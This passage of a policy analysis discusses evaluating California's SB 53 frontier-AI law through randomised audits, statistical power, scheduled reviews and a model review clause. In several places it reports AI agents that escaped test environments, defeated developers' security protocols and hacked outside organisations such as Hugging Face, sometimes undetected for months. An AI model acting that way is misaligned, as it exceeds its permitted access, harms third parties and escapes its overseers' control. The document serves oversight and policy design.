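A legislature can create a comparison group by phasing in a law, with start dates that differ by developer, model or obligation. It is too late to do this for SB 53's existing duties, but California could still phase in new ones, such as the mandatory audits that Newsom's panel of experts has proposed.

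The state could phase in a duty by developer, with a randomly chosen half of the companies starting a year early. Random selection matters because volunteers would probably be the most careful companies. During that year, an evaluator could compare the two groups to estimate the duty's effect on anything a company controls, such as its testing and security.

The estimate would probably be too low. If the duty raises the share of promised tests that companies run by 10 percentage points, but late starters gain 6 points by preparing in advance, the evaluator will see a difference of only 4. The state could discourage early preparation by announcing the order well ahead, rather than holding a last-minute draw that would make everyone prepare. But it can't stop the duty's effects from spreading when engineers change employers or companies copy a rival's published framework. The comparison also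 ends when the late starters begin, so it can't reveal effects that take several years to appear.

Phasing in a duty by model release would avoid treating whole companies differently. A company would tell the state that it planned to release a model, and a random draw would determine whether an outside assessor had to check that model's safeguards before release. An evaluator could then estimate the check's effect on outcomes specific to the model, such as how many safeguards were missing on release day. The evaluator would learn little about the check's effect on the security of model weights, because a company may keep all its models on the same servers.

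Companies would also apply what they learned from one assessment to their other models, making the assessed and unassessed models more alike. A company that disliked the result of the draw might withdraw its model and submit a slightly altered version, so the same result should apply to close variants.

Illinois already phases in its law by obligation, with frameworks and audits starting a year after the other duties. Since every company follows the same order, evaluators can still only compare results before and after each duty starts. A better design would have half the companies start with outside tests of model-weight security and the other half with staged incidents, then swap them after a year, so that each group serves as the comparison for the other. This comparison would exaggerate the benefit if companies moved staff to whichever area the state was checking, because security would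 then improve in the group being tested on it and worsen in the other.

Random audits can provide a comparison without delaying any of the law's basic duties. If officials assigned auditors themselves, as the panel suggested, doing so at random would show how much the findings depend on the auditor. To learn whether audits change companies' behaviour, officials would have to randomise which companies or topics get audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that Newsom's September order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. The state could randomise the order in which companies receive them.

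Officials could also vary the intensity of audits. Every company would have a basic audit each year, and officials would randomly draw five of the ten framework topics for detailed scrutiny. An evaluator could then see whether a company keeps more of its promises on a topic in the year after a detailed audit. The evaluator would need to use the same check for all ten topics, because a detailed audit finds a larger share of breaches than a basic one.

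If every topic has the same chance of selection, companies have an equal reason to behave well on all of them, so the comparison doesn't measure the deterrent effect of a possible audit. To measure it, the state could announce at the start of the year that five randomly chosen topics each have an 80 per cent chance of a detailed audit and the other five a 20 per cent chance. Better compliance on the high-chance topics before any auditor arrived would be evidence of deterrence, though part of the difference could again come from companies neglecting the low-chance topics.

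All these designs would benefit from baseline data. A statute could require companies to report, for the two years before a duty began, how many agent runs they made, which promised tests they completed and how many exceptions managers approved. SB 53 has no such requirement. Baseline figures alone would show how much practice had changed but not why, and they would miss any improvements companies made in anticipation of the duty more than two years before it began. Companies might also have kept poor records or be reluctant to admit old failures. A legislature could require them to preserve existing records from the day a bill is introduced, and bar penalties based only on the baseline report.

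### The arithmetic of six firms

Suppose a law covers six developers and the state draws three at random to start first. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. If the duty has no effect, each developer would get the same score in either group, so an evaluator can calculate the difference between the groups under each of the 20 draws. The p-value is the share of draws that would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Even if the three early starters get the three best scores, the p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05.

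| Developers, split evenly | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

A one-sided test checks only for improvement, while a two-sided test also checks whether the duty made things worse, which is a real possibility if companies respond by writing vaguer plans. With six companies, a two-sided test can never reach the conventional 0.05 significance level, and with the two developers in CSIS's count, no result could be statistically significant on either test.

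Reaching the minimum p-value would also take luck. If the early starters improved by 12, 9 and 7 points and the late starters by 6, 3 and 2, the p-value would be 0.05. If the best late starter had improved by 8 points instead, a second draw would give a difference at least as large, and the p-value would rise to 0.10.

If companies' scores follow a normal distribution and the duty raises them by one standard deviation, which is a large effect, this experiment has only about a 26 per cent chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level. With an effect twice that size, the chance is about 62 per cent. An evaluator who found no significant effect would therefore have weak grounds for saying that the duty didn't work.

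Baseline data can make the estimate more precise. If companies' scores before and after the duty takes effect have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier scores removes 64 per cent of the random variation. This improves precision nearly as much as tripling the number of companies, but a random draw of three companies from six still has only 20 possible outcomes.

Repeating the draw helps more. A new draw among six companies in each of two years gives 20 × 20, or 400, possible combinations, although an audit's effects may last into the second year and blur the comparison. Choosing five topics out of ten gives 252 possible draws within a single company. Random scrutiny by topic is therefore the most promising of these designs statistically, provided that auditing one topic has little effect on the others.

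It is tempting to count models instead of companies. Six companies with ten models each would provide 60 cases, but models from one company share staff, training methods and safeguards. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number = total models ÷ (1 + (models per company − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between companies. If ρ is 0.8, the 60 models are worth about 7 independent ones. Releasing 100 models each would raise that only to about 7.5. If the state assigned the duty by company, there would still be only 20 possible draws, however many models the companies released.

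### What random workplace inspections showed

California has randomised safety enforcement before. Its workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random, and economists later used them to test whether inspections reduce injuries.

AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected workplaces with others can give highly inaccurate results, even after statistical adjustment. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, which can make inspections look harmful. But injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection, which can make inspections look more useful than they are.

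Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 matched ones that were eligible for a random inspection but weren't chosen. They measured how each group changed over time, according to a US Department of Labor document of the same title. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison firms. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival of the firms.

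The study is good evidence that a regulator can run such an experiment and get a useful answer, but it would be hard to repeat with AI developers because there are so few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that changes in injury rates varied between workplaces with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 409 workplaces in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a 9-point fall. If each group had only three, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large to distinguish that fall from chance.

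The firms were also more independent of one another than frontier AI developers are. According to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2012), they were single-plant firms. The owner of one small factory may never hear that an inspector visited another, but every frontier developer would hear about an audit of OpenAI. Workplace injuries are also common and recorded in insurance claims, whereas an AI evaluator would have to use surrogate measures, and the companies would hold much of the data.

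Cal/OSHA's experiment also measured only the effect of adding an inspection, not whether workplace safety law works, because the same safety rules applied to both groups.

### Is it wrong to delay a safety duty?

Legislators who delay a duty for the sake of research risk the lives of people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. If they believe audits make a catastrophe less likely, they are knowingly leaving some companies more dangerous for a year. The danger also looks less remote than it did when SB 53 passed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and also cites agents that defeated their developers' security protocols.

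Supporters of experiments can reply that only the added scrutiny needs to be assigned at random. Every company would have to publish and follow its framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers from the start, just as every Californian workplace had to obey the safety rules whether or not it was inspected.

The reply is persuasive when auditors are scarce. If the state can audit only three of the six companies a year, the other three will have to wait under any system, and drawing lots is fairer than letting companies lobby for a later place. The reply is weaker if the state could audit all six at once. Legislators would then be withholding a possible protection. Their justification would have to be that nobody yet knows whether AI audits work, and that ineffective ones would use up experts whom the state needs elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues expect the choices California makes now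 to shape how it manages AI risk for years, so an early mistake could do lasting harm.

Uncertainty about whether audits work is a poor reason to withhold one from a company that shows signs of danger. A statute should let officials inspect any company at any time if they have specific grounds for concern. Evaluators should keep that company in its original group when they analyse the results, because moving it would undo the random assignment. If an audit uncovers a flaw that other developers may share, officials should warn them immediately, even though the warning will make the groups more alike. Limiting the wait for an audit to six months would reduce the risk further but shorten the comparison.

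Randomising only the scrutiny would leave every company with a framework, so nobody could use the results to estimate the effect of requiring one. But legislators would learn whether closer auditing makes companies keep more of their promises, which would help California decide how much auditing to require.

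## Scheduled legislative review

Comparisons between companies or periods help legislators only if somebody analyses them and reports the results. A statute can assign this work by requiring a scheduled review, which is an assessment of the law due by a fixed date. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only of which models and companies the law should apply to. California's first broader review of the law came from an executive order in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations.

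### Reviews, sunset clauses, reports and inquiries

Legislatures have several ways of returning to a law after passing it, and they produce different kinds of evidence.

| Device | What starts it | Main question | What happens to the law if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date in the statute | Is the law achieving its aims? | It continues |
| Sunset clause | An expiry date in the statute | Should the law continue? | It lapses |
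| Routine agency report | A recurring deadline | What did the agency do or receive? | It continues |
| Inquiry after an accident | The accident | Why did this happen? | It continues |

The difference between a review and a sunset clause matters most when legislators can't agree. In 2019 Texas legislators failed to pass a bill renewing the state's plumbing regulator, and Governor Greg Abbott had to use emergency powers to keep it running. If SB 53 had a sunset clause, a company that wanted to end the law would only need to delay the renewal bill. But the threat of expiry forces legislators to pay attention, so they could reasonably attach a sunset clause to an experimental provision, such as a trial of random audits, while leaving the rest of the law in place.

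California keeps an online register of the reports its agencies must file. One entry, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and has a space for the filing date. The register makes it easy to enforce a deadline because anyone can check whether a report has arrived, but an agency can file on time every year without finding out whether the law works.

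### What SB 53 tells the state to review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments relevant to the purposes of this chapter". That phrase is broad enough to include evidence about whether the law reduces risk. But the department only needs to make recommendations about the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and its report to legislators only needs to include those recommendations.

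The law also lists what the department must take into account:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it;
- how simple the definitions are to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

All of these concern the law's coverage, so the department could follow its instructions fully without ever reporting whether a company had kept the commitments in its safety plan.

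The definitions are still worth reviewing, because a fixed computing threshold goes out of date. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, only legislators can change it, and they don't have to respond to the department's advice. The yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports don't have to include an explanation of what the figures show about the law's effect.

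### How the 2026 review came about

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. The State of California cited agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It gave the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, until 16 November (59 days) to recommend changes to the law.

In the order, Newsom asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments on at least four subjects: placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, independently verifying companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the wider definition would cover. Newsom did not ask whether companies had followed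 their frameworks in SB 53's first nine months, or whether the law had made any of them safer.

Legislators were making their own inquiries at the same time. They questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing in October, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which may have known of cases that outsiders did not. The evidence the state has made public is mostly about the danger. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which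 models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and warns that more serious ones could follow.

Those incidents are good evidence that SB 53 has gaps. For example, the reporting rule missed the attack on Hugging Face, which is clear even without a comparison group. But they are much weaker evidence about the effects of the parts of the law that were in force, because more attacks might have happened without it. The review also came before the first deadline for any of SB 53's yearly reports.

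Some of the report's recommendations would make later evaluation easier. Besides audits and wider incident reporting, it proposes state baseline standards, which would give evaluators a common basis for comparison. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports, and the state wants the authority to cap that amount. The disclosures would help evaluators track recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

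According to UA.News, the report also proposes requiring the Office of Emergency Services to investigate every state-ordered model shutdown, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. These reviews would be useful for understanding particular failures, but there would be none in a year without a shutdown order. CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include a scheduled evaluation of SB 53.

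The recommendations had not become law by early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on third-party audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom planned another order to let agencies start preparing for new AI rules before legislators had passed them. Starting early could also give agencies a rare chance to collect baseline data on companies' practices before a new duty begins.

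### The Carnegie report

Six days before the state's deadline, the Carnegie Endowment published its own report, *Trust but Verify*. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and say California still needs a better capacity to evaluate models and a response to recursive self-improvement.

The two reports agree on much of this, but the state asked what to add to the law after a bad summer, while Carnegie asked how officials could make the existing approach work, for example by deciding how to sort incident reports. Carnegie's argument also gives a stronger reason for a scheduled review. If SB 53's purpose is to generate evidence for later policy, someone should eventually check whether the law produced that evidence and whether it was useful.

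Carnegie's verdict covers the design and early implementation of SB 53, not how far the law has changed companies' behaviour. Carnegie is independent of the state, but it is less clear how independent it is of the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the contributor who has since joined Anthropic, welcomed the state's report on the company's behalf.

### How other reviews have worked

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a much fuller review than SB 53 does. Article 112 requires the European Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, which resembles California's review of definitions. The Commission must also report on the whole regulation by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments where appropriate. An earlier report, due in August 2028, covers the effectiveness of supervision and governance. National authorities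 must give the Commission information on request. The main weakness is that the Commission, through its AI Office, also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it will be assessing its own work.

In the United Kingdom, a 2015 act requires ministers to put a review clause in many regulations that affect business, or explain why not. The first report is due within five years. It must state the regulation's objectives and assess whether they have been achieved, whether they are still appropriate, and whether a lighter rule could achieve them. These are good questions, but the department responsible for the regulation usually answers them itself. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of these reviews, has complained that departments often submit them late or not at all. The duty applies to regulations made by ministers, not to acts of Parliament, so a British equivalent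 of SB 53 passed as an act would need its own review clause.

American states have tried the harsher method. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and led to few agencies being abolished.

Texas has kept its system going. Most of its agencies face abolition about every 12 years unless legislators renew them. Before each deadline, the agency evaluates itself, and a commission made up mostly of legislators has its staff examine the agency and holds public hearings. Since 1977 Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere. The commission says that legislators have adopted around 80 per cent of its recommendations since 2001. That rate may be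 high partly because the commission avoids recommending what legislators are sure to reject, and adopting a recommendation doesn't prove that it was right.

Federal experience suggests that compulsory reviews often change little. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their regulations since 2001. Reviews required by statute most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do were more likely to lead to changes. In 2014 GAO looked at 246 reviews from a later campaign, in which agencies had largely picked the rules themselves. More than 90 per cent of these reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or remove a rule.

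Agencies tend to pick rules they already want to change, so these figures don't show that voluntary reviews are better at discovering problems. A review may also be useful even if it leaves a good rule unchanged. But agencies told GAO that missing data was one of the main obstacles to reviewing rules, and a legislature can address this problem when it drafts the law.

### What makes a review informative

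The evaluator should publish the questions and measures before seeing the results. Otherwise a governor could cite improved compliance in 2030 to defend the law or a rise in incidents to oppose it, depending on whether they already liked it. The evaluator can revise the questions and measures as the technology changes, provided it dates and explains each revision.

The evaluator should also be independent of anyone whose work is under review, which under SB 53 rules out the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services. A new regulator would have a stake in the findings too. For example, the proposed independent California AI Safety Commission, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed, would itself regulate frontier companies. The California State Auditor, an independent office that mostly investigates public agencies at legislators' request, is a better choice, although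 it would have to hire or borrow AI expertise.

The voluntary White House accord provides for a less independent review. Each signatory aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The committee's members may be independent of the managers, but they still have a duty to the company. The companies also agreed to hire external auditors, whose findings would be more useful to the public if the companies had to publish them.

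An evaluator without a budget will only summarise what companies have already published, and one without legal power to demand records may get the kind of answer that California's Attorney General says OpenAI gave to his subpoenas. The budget should cover the whole evaluation from the start, so that a governor or legislature that dislikes the early findings can't quietly cut off its funding.

The right date depends on how quickly the data accumulate. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent in the share of promised safety tests that companies run on time. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with 80 per cent power and a two-sided 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each period is

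n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

or about 79 tests. Six companies could easily have that many due in a year. For staged incidents, detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share that companies notice takes about 36 in each period. If testers stage two a year at each of the six companies, each period has to last three years, but with six a year at each company, one year is enough. A legislature that wants an earlier answer can therefore pay for more frequent measurement. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because repeated tests at one company aren't independent of one another.

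Finally, the law should require someone to respond to the report, because otherwise even a damning one can go unread. One legislature can't force a later one to vote, but a statute can require the governor to answer each recommendation in writing.

### A model clause

California could add a clause like this to SB 53:

1. By 1 April 2028, the State Auditor shall publish a plan for evaluating whether this chapter has changed developers' safety practices and reduced catastrophic risk. The plan shall state the measures, the comparisons and the results that would count as evidence against the chapter's effectiveness.
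2. Developers and state agencies shall give the State Auditor the records that the plan requires within 30 days of a request. The State Auditor shall protect confidential information but shall decide independently what to conclude from it.
3. The State Auditor shall publish an interim report by 1 March 2029, a full report by 1 March 2031 and a further full report every three years after that.
4. Within 90 days of each report, the Governor shall publish a response that accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives reasons.
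5. If a frontier model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, or a critical safety incident kills or injures anyone, the State Auditor shall publish a supplementary report within 120 days of the event becoming public. One report may cover several related events.
6. The Legislature shall set aside money for the evaluation through 2031 when this section takes effect.

The dates assume that legislators pass the clause in 2027 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2028, as ordinary Californian laws do.

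| Date | What happens | What the evaluator would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | Evaluation plan | Frameworks published since 2026, and voluntary ones from before |
| Mid-2028 | Developers hand over records for 2026 and 2027 | A partial baseline, from after SB 53 began |
| 1 March 2029 | Interim report | One full year of data on compliance |
| 1 March 2031 | Full report | Three years of data on compliance, incidents and test results |
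| 30 May 2031 | Governor's response is due | Written reasons for any recommendation the Governor rejects |

The clause comes too late for the evaluator to recover a proper baseline from before SB 53. In the 2031 report, the evaluator could state with some confidence whether companies were following their plans more closely than in 2028 and whether the surrogate measures had improved. The evaluator could conclude much less about what the law achieved in 2026, and so would do better to focus on duties that begin later, such as any new audit requirement.

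### Objections to scheduled reviews

Reviews can become a formality. The GAO figures support this concern, and SB 53's review is vulnerable to it because the department could recommend the same definitions every January. Fixing the measures in advance makes an empty review easier to recognise, and a written response makes a substantial one harder to ignore, but neither can make a governor take the review seriously. Spacing full reports three years apart should at least ensure that each contains something new.

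A review also gives companies an occasion to lobby for a weaker law. They have had some success before. According to the California Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 in several ways to address opponents' concerns, even after it had passed a committee 10–0. But companies can lobby in any year, and a published evaluation gives legislators evidence to check their claims against. Because the law continues by default, companies have to win a vote to weaken it, whereas under a sunset clause they would only have to block a vote to renew it. Supporters of regulation lobby too, and audit specialists have a professional interest in laws that require more audits. The evaluator should therefore publish every submission it receives.

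Companies can plan for a known review date more easily than for an executive order with a 59-day deadline, the alternative California has used. They may still object that they can't plan for rules that are always under review, because a training run can take months to prepare and they would have to pay to change testing built around one set of definitions. Legislators could promise a further six months' notice before ordinary changes take effect, and reserve immediate changes for emergencies.

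The strongest objection is that reviews are slow compared with AI development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. By March 2031, the models of 2028 will be long out of date, so evaluating how well they behaved would have little practical value. Findings about the companies may stay useful longer, such as whether they skip promised tests when a rival is about to release a model, or whether outside auditors catch them.

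Interim reports and event triggers would help with the rest. If the model clause had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's 21 July announcement of the attack would have triggered a report by 18 November, the same day Newsom released the one he had ordered. The review would have been no faster, but it wouldn't have depended on the governor ordering it. The State Auditor would have had to explain both what the incident revealed about SB 53 and what to add to the law.

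A review triggered by an event begins just after something has gone wrong. The next few months would probably bring fewer incidents anyway, as with workplace injuries after an unusually bad year, so evaluators could wrongly credit the law for the improvement. A supplementary report should therefore explain the failure and recommend urgent repairs, and leave any estimate of the law's overall effect to the scheduled report.
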